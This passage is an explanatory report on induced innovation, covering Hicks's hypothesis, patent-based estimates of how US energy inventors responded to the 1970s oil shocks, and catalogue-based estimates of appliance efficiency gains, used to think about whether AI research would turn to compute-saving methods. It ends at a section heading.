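# How fast and how far innovation shifts after input price shocks, and what this implies for saving compute in AI research

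## What induced innovation is and how its speed is measured

Induced innovation is the effect of relative input prices on the direction of new technology. When fuel, labor or a raw material becomes more expensive relative to a producer's other inputs, inventors have more reason to look for methods that use less of it. Economists have discussed this effect since the 1930s, mostly in relation to wages and energy prices. It is now relevant to how soon artificial intelligence (AI) research would turn to methods that need less computing power if AI systems made research labor plentiful while computing power for experiments stayed scarce.

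How quickly innovation responds to a scarce input matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and they list compute for experiments among the inputs that could limit it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of this loop, mentions the same risk but leaves it to later work. The underlying disagreement is about how far thinking can replace testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, present both sides. More researchers could design and select experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, or ideas might always need a large, expensive test eventually. Past shortages can't settle this disagreement, but they can show how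 long inventors in other fields took to respond when an input became expensive, and how much they redirected their work.

Experiment compute, the scarce input in this question, is the computing power an AI developer spends on research runs, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. It is a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs behind released models at 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, which counted final runs separately from the "derisking runs" that prepare for them. The remaining spending is somewhat broader than experiment compute because it also covers generating synthetic training data. Other accounts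 divide the money differently. Whitfill and Wu, for example, use a press report that put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at only a third of its training compute.

### Hicks's proposition

The hypothesis goes back to the economist John Hicks. In "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) proposed that a change in relative input prices is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that economises on whatever has become relatively expensive. He wanted to explain why so many inventions seemed to save labor, and argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the labor force for centuries, which made labor relatively expensive. In the AI case, labor would instead grow faster than compute, which is a form of capital.

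Hicks offered no measurements. He allowed that the predominance of labor-saving inventions might partly be an illusion, because they cause more social friction and so attract more notice. Forty years later, in *Los resortes del crecimiento económico*, he wrote that he no longer considered the chapter very important and had moved away from its basic ideas, although other economists were still building on it.

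Substitution is easy to mistake for induced innovation, but it requires no new idea. When an input becomes more expensive, buyers may switch to goods that need little of it, and producers may adopt existing methods that were unprofitable at the old prices. Innovation begins when someone searches for a method that does not yet exist. An AI developer that runs fewer experiments and has its researchers think longer about each one is substituting labor for compute. It innovates if it devises a new way to predict the result of a large run from a small one.

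Substitution and invention are hard to separate in data. Hicks counted the search for new methods as one of the ways one input replaces another, and concluded that substitution and invention could not really be analysed separately. If use of an expensive input falls over a few months, the cause is probably substitution, but a fall over twenty years will include a good deal of invention.

He also distinguished induced inventions from "autonomous" ones, which would have occurred whatever happened to prices. Any count of inventions after a shock includes both, so a rise in the count is weak evidence of induced innovation without an estimate of how many would have occurred anyway. Some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, so producers have no reason to keep them once prices fall back. Others would have been profitable at the old prices too, had anyone looked for them, and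 producers keep using these whatever happens to prices later.

Hicks's text is also unclear about whether he meant the direction or the rate of innovation, as Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) observe in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. Direction is which inputs or features new technology improves, and rate is how much new technology appears in total. They represent the air conditioners that manufacturers could build at a given date as a curve, with production cost on one axis and energy use on the other. If the curve moves toward the origin, manufacturers can build models that both cost less and use less energy, so the overall technology has improved. If the slope changes so that an extra bit of energy efficiency costs less than before, the direction has shifted toward saving energy. Manufacturers can also offer more of the energy-efficient models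 already on the curve, which Newell and colleagues call model substitution.

Ordinary profit-seeking can explain why a price shock changes the direction of innovation, since a firm gains by aiming its research at reducing the cost that has grown. Explaining a change in the total rate of innovation requires a further assumption, for instance that firms search harder after any disturbance. The distinction matters for AI because work on compute-saving methods could displace other research and leave total progress no faster.

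### From a price shock to a saving

A price shock leads to lower use of the input through a series of steps, each with its own delay. Researchers can measure the response at any of several steps, and much confusion about how fast innovation responds comes from comparing measurements taken at different steps.

| Step | What happens | Where a researcher can look |
|---|---|---|
| Changed expectations | Firms conclude that the input will stay dear | No direct record; researchers infer it from past prices |
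| New projects | Money and people move to input-saving research | R&D spending |
| Patent application | An inventor files for legal protection | Patent counts or shares, by application date |
| Product | A firm puts a new model on sale | Specifications and prices in catalogues |
| Adoption | Buyers install the new equipment | Sales and installation records |
| Lower use | The economy needs less of the input per unit of output | Fuel, labor or material consumption |

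Turning a patent into a product can take years. Newell and colleagues cite a 1980 study by the US Energy Information Administration, which found that major retooling to save energy took one and a half to two years for a single appliance model and longer for a whole product line. A typical cycle for new models could therefore take three years or more. Product data are also limited, since the averages in the 1999 study cover the models on offer and are not weighted by the number of units sold.

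Input use is the hardest measure to interpret. It reflects the last step of the chain, but it can also change on the first day, because people turn down their thermostats and drive more slowly as soon as fuel prices rise. A quick fall in consumption is therefore not evidence of quick innovation. Consumption may also fall slowly despite a burst of inventions, because few buyers have installed them yet.

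### What patents record

Most of the evidence on speed comes from patents, whose great advantage is detail. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, points out that R&D spending data usually give only totals for an industry or a broad purpose, whereas patent classes can separate a device that controls nitrogen oxides from one that controls sulfur dioxide. Each patent also includes the inventor's home country, a description and citations to earlier patents.

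Researchers sort patents by application date because it is close to when the research was done. Grants come later, after an examination whose length is unrelated to input prices, so sorting by grant date would add the patent office's delay to the inventor's. Sorting by application date has a smaller problem, which is that it undercounts the most recent years. In the period Popp (1999) studied in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, applications in the United States became public only once the patent was granted. He scaled up the counts using the usual delay between application and grant. His grant records ran to 1994, but he used applications only up to 1990, a cutoff at which just 1% of the eventual patents were still missing.

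Using a field's share of all patents instead of its patent count addresses another problem, which is that inventors' readiness to patent changes with the law and business conditions. These changes can swamp the effect of prices. Total successful US domestic applications in Popp's data fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then rose to 59,032 by 1990. A field that held exactly 1% of all patents throughout would have gone from about 549 a year to 315 and back up to 590, even though inventors had not shifted toward or away from it. Dividing by the total removes any influence that acts on all fields alike.

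A field's share of patents measures the direction of innovation but barely measures its rate. If all patenting halves and energy patenting falls by a third, the energy share rises. Using the share also assumes that nothing specific to the field changed inventors' readiness to patent.

Patent counts leave out the many inventions that firms keep secret because patenting would require publishing them. How often firms do this varies by industry. Most patents have little commercial value, so a count combines a few important inventions with many trivial ones. A patent also doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. Patents are good evidence that inventors changed what they worked on, weaker evidence of how much technology improved, and very weak evidence that anyone saved anything.

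### Elasticities and shadow prices

The price elasticity of innovation is the percentage change in some measure of innovation, such as a patent share, for a one percent change in an input's price. Suppose the price of fuel rises by 10% and fuel-saving patents go from 2.0% to 2.1% of all patents. The share has grown by 5%, so the elasticity is 0.5. The long-run elasticity is the same ratio measured after innovation has fully responded to the price change.

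The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to labor, a developer that minimises its costs will cut its ratio of compute to labor by about 5% if σ is 0.5 and by about 17% if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the developer ends up spending a larger share of its budget on the input that became more expensive. That share shrinks when σ is above 1, because the inputs are then easy to substitute for each other.

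The value of σ for AI research is unknown. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of a model to 27 yearly observations from four developers. With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. When the input was the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ because each unit of computation became much cheaper over the period, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive as models grew. Whether compute has become scarce therefore depends on whether a researcher needs raw computation or frontier-scale experiments.

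Market prices can hide scarcity in another way, so economists also use the shadow price, which is what one more unit of an input would be worth to its user. For example, a research team might have a fixed weekly quota of chip-hours and no way to buy more. If an extra 100 hours would save the team $1,000 of researchers' time, the shadow price is $10 an hour, even if cloud providers rent the same chip for $2 an hour.

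Plentiful AI labor would raise this hidden price relative to the price of labor. In the standard production function that Whitfill and Wu use, the value of an extra unit of compute relative to an extra unit of labor is proportional to the labor-to-compute ratio raised to the power 1/σ. Doubling labor while compute stays fixed multiplies that relative value by 4 if σ is 0.5, but by only about 1.4 if σ is 2. So the harder it is to replace compute with labor, the stronger the incentive to invent ways to use less compute. The energy studies could use posted prices, but anyone studying compute inside an AI developer would have to infer the price from the developer's behavior.

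### The geometric lag model

To estimate how fast innovation responds from price and patent data, a researcher has to assume how the response is spread over time. A common choice is the geometric lag model, in which inventors predict an input's future price from current and past prices, giving older prices less weight. This year's price has weight 1, last year's has weight λ, the year before that λ², and so on, where the adjustment coefficient λ is between 0 and 1. Multiplying every weight by 1 − λ makes them add up to 1.

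Now let the price rise once and stay up, and count the year of the shock as year 0. By year t the new price has entered the average t + 1 times, and the share of the long-run response that has arrived is

1 − λ^(t+1).

With λ = 0.5, half of the response comes in the year of the shock itself and three quarters by the year after. A higher λ means a longer memory and a slower response:

| Year after the shock | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
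|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 49% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 4 | 97% | 67% |

The mean lag, the average delay of the response, is λ/(1 − λ). The median lag, the time by which half of the response has arrived, is about ln 0.5 / ln λ. For λ = 0.5, both equal one year. The median is measured from the start of the shock year, so a median of one year matches the 50% in the table's top row. For λ = 0.8, the mean lag is 4 years and the median about 3.1, because a long tail of late responses raises the mean. Popp's estimate of λ for US energy patents, 0.829, implies a mean lag of nearly five years.

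The speed of a response is separate from its size, so a response can be fast but tiny. If the long-run elasticity is 0.4 and the price rises by 10%, the patent share will eventually grow by about 4%. With λ = 0.5, it is 2% above its original level in the year of the shock and 3% above it a year later. If the price rises for only one year and then returns to its old level, the response fades. With the same λ, the patent share is 2% above its original level in the year of the rise, 1% the next year and 0.5% the year after.

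Even after a permanent price rise, the actual response may not level off as it does in the model. Inventors build on the knowledge stock, which is the earlier inventions in their field. Popp (2002), the published version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, found that both prices and the quality of existing knowledge strongly affected energy patenting. When inventors use up the easier ideas, patenting can decline while the input is still expensive.

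The shape of the estimated delay also depends partly on the researcher's choice of model. A geometric lag always puts the largest yearly step in the year of the shock, which is implausible wherever a project needs two years of work before there is anything to patent. Newell and colleagues used only the energy price from three years earlier, so their model shows no response for three years and then the full response at once. The 1999 version of Popp's study used the current and previous year's prices, which forces the whole direct effect of a price rise to arrive within a year.

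## US energy patents after the oil shocks

US energy prices jumped after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, rose again after the Iranian revolution of 1979, peaked in 1981 and then fell. The economist David Popp used this rise and fall to measure how inventors respond when an input becomes expensive. His study, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002, covers US patents from 1970 to 1994.

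### What inventors patented

The US patent office sorts inventions into more than 50,000 subclasses. In his 1999 draft, Popp arranged the energy-related subclasses into 22 groups. Half covered energy supply, such as solar power, wind power and making liquid fuel from coal, and half covered energy demand, such as heat pumps, insulated windows and the recovery of industrial waste heat. In the published article, he estimated price effects for 11 technologies.

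The full collection Popp described in 1998 held more than 40,000 patents, but he used only those of American inventors, because foreign inventors respond to conditions his data left out. He also dropped patents held by government agencies, to see how federal research money affected private inventors.

Solar patents rose fastest, from 10 applications by Americans in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The embargo began in October 1973, so either inventors filed most of the extra 1973 applications in the last three months of the year, or interest in solar power was already growing before oil prices rose.

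The table gives successful applications for some of the groups in the 1999 draft. The last two rows add up all the supply groups and all the demand groups.

| Field | 1972 | 1975 | 1977 | 1981 | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 10 | 218 | 367 | 208 | 85 | 26 |
| Wind power | 7 | 37 | 29 | 37 | 9 | 6 |
| Liquid fuel from coal | 27 | 45 | 88 | 100 | 34 | 16 |
| Heat exchange (general) | 340 | 418 | 505 | 382 | 286 | 337 |
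| Continuous casting | 67 | 46 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 33 |
| All supply groups | 175 | 501 | 770 | 610 | 337 | 272 |
| All demand groups | 481 | 553 | 644 | 547 | 410 | 485 |

Solar power is not representative of the other fields. Between 1972 and 1977, supply patents, most of which describe substitutes for oil, more than quadrupled. Demand patents, most of which describe ways to get the same result from less energy, grew by about a third. The demand row is therefore more relevant to how inventors learn to use less of an input.

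Patents for continuous casting, burning waste as fuel and fuel cells did not follow energy prices, and Popp attributes these exceptions to other economic conditions. Continuous casting, which shapes molten metal without first making ingots, also saves raw material, so its patents followed the price of ore. Burning waste became more attractive in the 1980s as landfill space ran short. Fuel cells let utilities add capacity in small units, which suited them after they had overestimated demand in the 1970s and built too many large power plants.

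Popp measures each field's share of all domestic patents, which adjusts for the fall in total patenting. The 22 groups together had 800 patents in 1971 and 747 in 1985, but their share rose from about 1.5% to about 2.4%. By 1990, after energy prices had fallen, it was down to about 1.3%.

### How Popp measured existing knowledge

High prices make an energy invention more valuable but no easier to find. Popp therefore used patent citations to measure how much useful earlier work inventors in each field could build on. Applicants must cite any related earlier patents they know of, and patent examiners add others and remove irrelevant ones. If later inventors often cite patents from a given year, that year's work was probably useful to them.

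Popp calculated the probability that one patent cites another rather than simply counting citations, since a patent can collect more citations just because more patents follow it. Suppose inventors filed 50 solar applications in 1980, containing 25 citations to the 100 solar patents granted in 1975. There were 50 × 100 possible citations, so the probability is 25/5,000, or 0.5%.

He then fitted this probability, p, to a model in which L is the number of years between the grant of the old patent and the application for the new one:

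p = γ × α(cited year) × α(citing year) × e^(−β₁L) × (1 − e^(−β₂L)).

The β₁ term captures knowledge going out of date, and the β₂ term captures news of it spreading. The factor γ allows for fields in which patents cite each other more often. The citing-year factor allows for changes in practice, such as computer records that made old patents easier to find. The remaining factor, α, is an estimate of how useful the cited year's patents were to later inventors. Popp set it to 1 for 1970.

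In the 1999 draft, Popp included the previous year's α directly in the regression explaining patenting. Only 12 of the 22 groups had enough patents to estimate α, so he used a time trend for the others. In the published article, he built a knowledge stock weighted by citations, so patents from frequently cited years added more to it.

### The size and speed of the response

The published estimates are a long-run elasticity of 0.354 and an adjustment coefficient, λ, of 0.829. If the energy price doubles permanently, the patent share of an average energy field eventually rises by about 28%, since 2^0.354 is about 1.28. The first-year elasticity is only 17% of the long-run value (0.354 × 0.171 = 0.061), so the share rises by about 4% in the first year. It is about 8% above its original level in the second year, 16% in the fifth and 23% in the tenth.

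This is a modest response to a doubling in price, and much smaller than the jump in solar patents. It is an average over 11 technologies and holds the knowledge stock constant. New patents change that stock, so the actual path can rise above this one or fall below it.

The mean and median lags reported with these estimates are almost certainly swapped. Popp's 2003 review gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median lag of 4.86 years, but with λ = 0.829 the standard formulas give a mean of 4.85 years and a median of 3.70. Rounding explains the small remaining differences, because an unrounded λ of 0.8294 gives 4.86 and 3.71. Later literature repeats the swap. Popp's conclusion that more than half of the effect arrives within five years holds either way, since 61% of the modeled response arrives by the end of the fifth year.

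The raw counts rose faster than the model's median suggests. Patents across all 22 groups rose from 656 in 1972 to a peak of 1,425 in 1978, and half of that increase came by 1975, two years after the embargo. One reason is that applying costs little and a patent protects an invention from the filing date, so inventors have good reason to file well before they have a product. Another possible reason is that some of the early patents needed little new research.

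### Ideas taken off the shelf

In the 1999 draft, Popp estimated the effects of the current and previous year's energy prices separately for supply and demand technologies. For demand technologies, the elasticity was 0.801 for the current price and 0.268 for the previous year's. For supply technologies, the elasticities were 1.080 and −0.887, respectively.

A negative number here means that most of solar inventors' response to expensive energy was temporary, not that expensive energy discouraged them. If the energy price rises by 1% and stays there, the supply share rises by 1.08% in the first year. From the second year both elasticities apply, and the share is only 0.19% above its old level. The demand share is 0.80% above its old level in the first year and 1.07% above it from the second.

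Popp's explanation is that engineers may already have known how to build many supply inventions before the crisis, but nobody could sell them while oil was cheap. When the price rose, inventors patented these ideas with little new research. Most demand technologies were already on the market, but improving them meant starting new R&D projects.

He inferred this from the pattern of the elasticities and did not trace individual inventions to their origins. A rush of speculative early filings could produce a similar burst. The explanation still fits the solar counts well, since few research projects could have started after October 1973 and produced a hundred patent applications in 1974. If it is right, the speed of the first response depends a good deal on how many unused ideas a field has when the shock arrives, and it does not predict the pace in later years.

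### Why patenting peaked before prices

Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the 22 groups peaked in the late 1970s. Together the groups had 1,425 patents in 1978, about 1,290 in both 1979 and 1980, and 1,157 in 1981. The second oil shock therefore did not produce a second rise in patenting. Solar patents fell from 367 in 1977 to 208 in 1981 while energy became more expensive.

Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns within each field, with firms moving their researchers to other fields as the easier ideas ran out. In most groups his citation estimates fell over time, so newer energy patents were less useful to later inventors than older ones had been.

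Changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge had a larger estimated effect on patenting than changes in energy prices. In the 1999 regression, a 1% change in usefulness changed a field's patent share by 0.259%. Usefulness changed by an average of 26% from one year to the next, enough to change patenting by almost 7%. Energy prices changed by an average of 5.78% a year, enough to change patenting by 3.4%. Even at the height of the energy crisis, rising prices increased patenting by only about 5% a year.

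The decline in the usefulness of patents varied by technology. In fuel cells and continuous casting, where inventors had patented heavily in the 1960s, usefulness was low in the 1970s and peaked around 1980, after new discoveries made the work promising again. Diminishing returns in energy research do not mean that research as a whole was becoming less productive, because researchers can leave a depleted field for a better one.

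Popp later examined the citations more closely in *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* and found diminishing returns both over time and within a single year. When a shock draws many people into a field at once, patent counts overstate the gain, because the average patent contributes less in a year with many others.

Citations may exaggerate the decline, though. If each new patent cites about five earlier ones in its field, and the number of earlier patents doubles, the chance that it cites any particular one falls by half. A burst of patenting would therefore somewhat lower a field's measured usefulness even if good ideas remained plentiful. This effect can't explain the whole decline, because solar patents granted in 1975, when the field was already growing quickly, were unusually likely to be cited. The missing second wave is also evidence of diminishing returns, and it doesn't depend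 on citations.

### How far the estimates depend on the model

Popp changed his model between drafts, so comparing the versions shows how much the results depend on his choices. In the 1999 version, for all technologies together, he estimated an elasticity of 0.125 for the current energy price and 0.462 for the previous year's. A doubling in price would then raise a field's patent share by about 9% in the first year and 50% from the second year on. The published estimates imply 4% in the first year and 28% after a much longer wait. The 1999 model could not produce a slow response, so its results are not independent evidence that patenting responded quickly. The estimated long-run effect also fell by about two fifths between the two versions.

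Popp also ran the 1999 regressions without any measure of existing knowledge, and again with a simple time trend in its place. The table shows the elasticity in the first year of a lasting price rise and the total elasticity from the second year onward, which is the sum of the elasticities for the current and previous years' prices.

| Control for existing knowledge | Technologies | First year | From second year |
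|---|---|---|---|
| Citation measure | All | 0.125 | 0.587 |
| Citation measure | Supply | 1.080 | 0.193 |
| Citation measure | Demand | 0.801 | 1.069 |
| None | All | 1.289 | 0.520 |
| None | Supply | 0.903 | 0.575 |
| None | Demand | 0.008 | 0.112 |
| Time trend only | All | 1.896 | 1.437 |
| Time trend only | Supply | 1.629 | 1.984 |
| Time trend only | Demand | −0.267 | −2.596 |

With a time trend, the estimates for demand technologies make no sense. An elasticity of −2.596 would mean that doubling energy prices cuts energy-saving patents by more than 80%. Popp reports in his 2003 review that a time trend also made the price effect negative in the published study.

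He takes this as evidence for the citation measure. Returns fall most when energy research is busiest, which is when prices are high, so a regression that ignores falling returns wrongly attributes the decline to high prices. A time trend cannot fix this because it assumes that returns fall steadily, but in several fields they fell and then recovered.

The argument is sound up to a point, but the result for demand technologies still depends heavily on one constructed variable, the citation measure. The price effect on energy-saving patents is above 1 with this measure and almost disappears without it. The effect on all technologies together is positive in every version, but from the second year its size ranges from 0.520 to 1.437.

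The split between the first and second years is even less certain. With the citation measure, the first-year elasticity is 0.125 for all technologies together, but 1.080 for supply technologies and 0.801 for demand technologies. One would expect the combined figure to lie between those two. Energy prices in neighboring years are usually similar, so a regression has little information to separate their effects.

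Popp's method also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The 1999 regressions cover 17 groups, because he merged the smallest ones, and only 20 years. To allow for events that affect several groups at once, the method estimates 153 variances and covariances from those 20 years of data, then treats them as exact. The resulting t-statistic on the time trend is about 75, which deserves little trust given that the usual threshold for statistical significance is 2.

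Adding more groups would not rule out other causes, because all of them faced roughly the same history of energy prices, one long rise and one long fall. Anything else that rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s could have caused part of the change in patenting.

### Federal research money

Federal spending on energy research is the most obvious candidate. The government expanded it in the 1970s, and it fell sharply a year after President Reagan took office in 1981. Prices and research funding also fell within a few years of each other elsewhere. *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies* (2012), which draws on about 73,000 patents filed worldwide between 1970 and 2009, links the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s to several decades of low research investment. Energy patenting stagnated between 1980 and 2000.

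Popp included federal research spending in his regressions and found that it had little effect. In the 1999 draft, a 1% increase in this spending raised the patent share of supply technologies by about 0.27% over two years and had almost no effect on the share of demand technologies. He estimated that it would take more than $100 million in extra federal money to induce one new patent, whereas firms spent about $1 million on research for each new patent.

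The timing also supports him. Energy patenting began to fall under President Carter, when federal support was at its highest, so funding cuts cannot explain why the decline started, though they could partly explain why it continued.

The estimate itself is less convincing. Congress and the president funded energy research partly because energy was expensive, so Popp needed a source of variation in funding that was unrelated to prices. He used the previous year's funding and the party that held the presidency the year before. Democrats held it only from 1977 to 1981, so with the one-year delay the party variable mostly picks out 1978 to 1981, when energy prices were near their peak. That variable can hardly separate the effect of federal funding from that of prices.

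The purpose of the spending also changed. Before Reagan, the government paid for large projects to bring new technologies to market, such as synthetic fuel from coal. These projects could replace private research. Afterwards, the government concentrated on long-term, high-risk work that firms could build on. Popp did not have enough data to test whether the effect changed with the policy. Tax credits are a further complication because Popp listed them among his control variables in 1998 but did not mention them when he described the data a year later.

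### Expected prices and energy policy

Inventors care about the price of energy when their product reaches the market, perhaps ten years later. Popp himself acknowledges that past prices are an imperfect measure of what inventors expect. Energy cost about the same in 1979 as in 1984, but in 1979 people expected prices to rise.

The lag implied by a λ of 0.829 could arise because research projects take years to produce a patent, or because inventors needed several years of high prices before they believed that expensive energy would last. The price data cannot distinguish these explanations. If disbelief caused most of the delay, inventors would respond faster to a shortage that everyone expected to continue, but that expectation would help much less if the research itself caused the delay.

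*Do energy prices induce progress in energy-related technology*, a comparison of Japan, the European Union and the United States, offers some tentative support for the idea that expectations about future prices affect innovation. In Japan and the European Union, energy taxes rose consistently relative to prices, and so did energy-saving patents. One interpretation is that inventors trusted taxes to keep prices high but expected the price swings of the oil crises to pass. This is in doubt, however, because patents followed about the same pattern in the United States, which had no such taxes.

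In some later cross-country studies, the effect of oil prices on innovation shrinks or loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for energy and environmental policy. Subsidies, standards and public research programs may therefore explain innovation that earlier work attributed to prices.

There are two good replies. First, governments often adopt such policies because energy has become expensive, so comparing countries with the same policies removes part of what the price caused and makes the estimated price effect too small. Second, a fuel tax or an efficiency standard makes energy-saving inventions more valuable, just as expensive oil does. Both replies support the idea that scarcity steers invention, but they don't show that 0.354 measures the effect of market prices alone, since Popp's figure may include some of the effect of the policies that accompanied expensive oil.

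## Energy efficiency in air conditioners and water heaters

Patents show what inventors worked on, but not whether better products went on sale. Newell and colleagues (1999, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) instead traced three household appliances over several decades and estimated how much energy prices and government rules had changed the models on offer.

### The catalog data

Most of the data came from the catalogs of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which gave each model's price, capacity and energy use. The table shows the average model on sale in the first and last year of each series. An air conditioner's efficiency is the cooling it delivers per hour, in British thermal units (Btu), for each watt of power. A water heater's efficiency is the number of gallons of water it can warm by 90°F with 1,000 Btu of gas.

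| Product | Years | Models | Efficiency, first year | Efficiency, last year | Yearly fall in real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1958–1993 | 735 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 2.2% |
| Central air conditioners | 1967–1988 | 275 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 1.8% |
| Gas water heaters | 1962–1993 | 415 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.9% |

The energy price in the study is the price of electricity or gas relative to what manufacturers paid for labor, capital and materials. Both relative prices were lowest in the early 1970s and peaked in the mid-1980s, after rising about 35% for electricity and about 85% for gas. The shock to air conditioners, which run on electricity, was therefore fairly mild.

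Because catalogs list prices rather than production costs, Newell and colleagues divided each model's price by an index of the industry's input prices and treated the result as its real cost. This works only if manufacturers and Sears kept their percentage markups constant across models and years.

### The transformation surface

The transformation surface adds capacity to the curve of cost and energy use from the first section. It contains every combination of the three that manufacturers can offer at a given date. For an air conditioner with two characteristics, energy use f and cooling capacity c, the study approximates the production cost k as

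ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c.

The β terms are elasticities. For room air conditioners in 1975, β₁ was −0.387 and β₂ was 0.919. If a model cost $300, a version with the same cooling capacity that used 10% less energy would cost about $312. A version with 10% more capacity and 10% more energy use, and therefore the same efficiency, would cost about $316.

Saving energy was much more expensive in central air conditioners and gas water heaters than in room air conditioners. In 1975, cutting energy use by 1% added about 0.4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 1.25% to that of a central air conditioner and 4% to that of a gas water heater.

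Newell and colleagues let the surface change over time and also let α and β₁ depend on federal efficiency standards and the energy price three years earlier. If higher energy prices lower α, all models become cheaper to build, which is an effect on the rate of innovation. If higher energy prices move β₁ closer to zero, extra efficiency becomes cheaper, which is an effect on the direction of innovation.

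### How new technology differs from a new choice of models

An example with invented numbers shows how the study separates new technology from model substitution. Suppose a typical buyer's cheapest option is an air conditioner that costs $400 to buy and $200 to run over its life, and that β₁ is −0.5.

| What changes | Purchase cost | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 | 100 |
| Overall progress cuts cost and energy use by 20% | $320 | 80 |
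| β₁ moves from −0.5 to −0.4 | $341 | 68 |
| The energy price rises by 25% | $364 | 58 |

With overall progress, the buyer spends less but keeps the same balance of purchase and running costs. When β₁ changes, extra efficiency becomes cheaper, so a more efficient model becomes the buyer's best choice even at the old energy price. The last row shows model substitution. Manufacturers could already build the 58-unit model, but it wasn't worth buying until energy became more expensive.

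The size of this last step depends on β₁. In the theoretical model, a 1% rise in the energy price reduces the best appliance's energy use by 1/(1 − β₁) percent. The 1975 estimates imply reductions of 0.72% for room air conditioners, 0.45% for central ones and 0.20% for water heaters. The energy use of water heaters could therefore respond weakly even if their makers took energy prices into account.

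### Effects on direction and rate

The table gives the estimated effects of the energy price, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if its absolute value is at least about twice its standard error. A positive number in the direction column means that higher energy prices made it cheaper to build a more efficient model. A negative number in the rate column means that higher energy prices made all models cheaper.

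| Product | Direction (effect on β₁) | Rate (effect on α) |
|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 0.410 (0.125) | 0.043 (0.088) |
| Central air conditioners | 0.968 (0.566) | −0.421 (0.286) |
| Gas water heaters | −0.056 (0.263) | −0.073 (0.065) |

Energy prices have a clear but small effect on the direction of innovation in room air conditioners. A 10% rise in the energy price moves β₁ from about −0.36 to −0.32, so the extra cost of a model that uses 10% less energy falls from about 3.9% to 3.5%.

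The evidence for central air conditioners is weaker. The estimate is significant at the 5% level only when Newell and colleagues assume that energy prices had no effect on the overall rate of innovation. Under that assumption, it is 1.291. For water heaters, they found no effect on the direction of innovation. Because the two kinds of air conditioner share much of their technology, the three products amount to two cases, and only air conditioners showed a response.

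None of the effects on the rate is statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the change in cost caused by a 10% rise in the energy price run from −1% to +2% for room air conditioners, −2% to +0.5% for water heaters, and −9% to +1% for central air conditioners. The evidence that price did not change the rate is therefore reasonably good for room air conditioners and water heaters but inconclusive for central air conditioners.

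Overall progress was still substantial. In the 1998 working paper, Newell and colleagues estimated that new technology had halved the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner and cut that of a water heater by about a fifth. In the mid-1970s, the underlying trend in central air conditioners and water heaters worked against efficiency, because purchase costs were falling faster than running costs, but it later reversed.

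Changing markups could distort all these estimates. Cohen, Glachant and Söderberg (2017), in *The Impact of Energy Prices on Product Innovation*, studied refrigerators in the United Kingdom from 2002 to 2007 and estimated that a 10% rise in the electricity price led manufacturers to cut the price of a given model by 6.1%. The cuts were largest for models with high running costs. If Sears's suppliers did the same, inefficient models became cheaper relative to efficient ones as energy prices rose, which made efficiency look more expensive to build than it was. That bias would hide part of a shift toward efficiency, so it can't explain the result for room air conditioners. Lower markups on all models would look like faster overall progress, which Newell and colleagues did not find.

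### How much of the gain went with energy prices

The study's best-known result is that one-quarter to one-half of the improvement in efficiency since 1973 was associated with higher energy prices. To estimate this share, Newell and colleagues first related yearly changes in average efficiency to energy prices, labels, standards and the estimated movements of the surface. They then simulated 1973 to 1993 twice, once with actual energy prices and once with prices held at their 1973 level, and attributed the difference in efficiency to prices. By 1993, the relative price of electricity was 24% above its 1973 level, and that of gas was 69% above.

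| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to standards | 7.1% | not applicable | 7.6% |
| Neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |
| Energy prices as a share of the total | 28% | 27% | 46% |

The parts don't add up exactly because the model is nonlinear. The upper end of the range, nearly one-half, comes from water heaters, which improved least. For room air conditioners, the price effect of 8.2% has a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could plausibly be zero.

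Little of this price effect seems to come from new designs. For water heaters, energy prices had no detectable effect on the direction of progress, so almost all of the 5.1% must be model substitution. For air conditioners, the estimated changes in direction had almost no relation to average efficiency (coefficients of −0.053 and 0.047, against a theoretical value of 1), so model substitution must account for nearly all of the simulated price effect there too. This split is unreliable because the rate and direction of progress moved closely together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and because the price terms could also include the effect of some new designs. The one-quarter to one-half range is best read as an estimate for the whole mix of models on sale, not for invention.

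Newell and colleagues call the remainder, which neither prices nor standards explain, "autonomous", but point out that government-funded research or other factors they did not measure could have caused it. It could also include responses to energy prices that took longer than their model allowed.

### Labels and minimum standards

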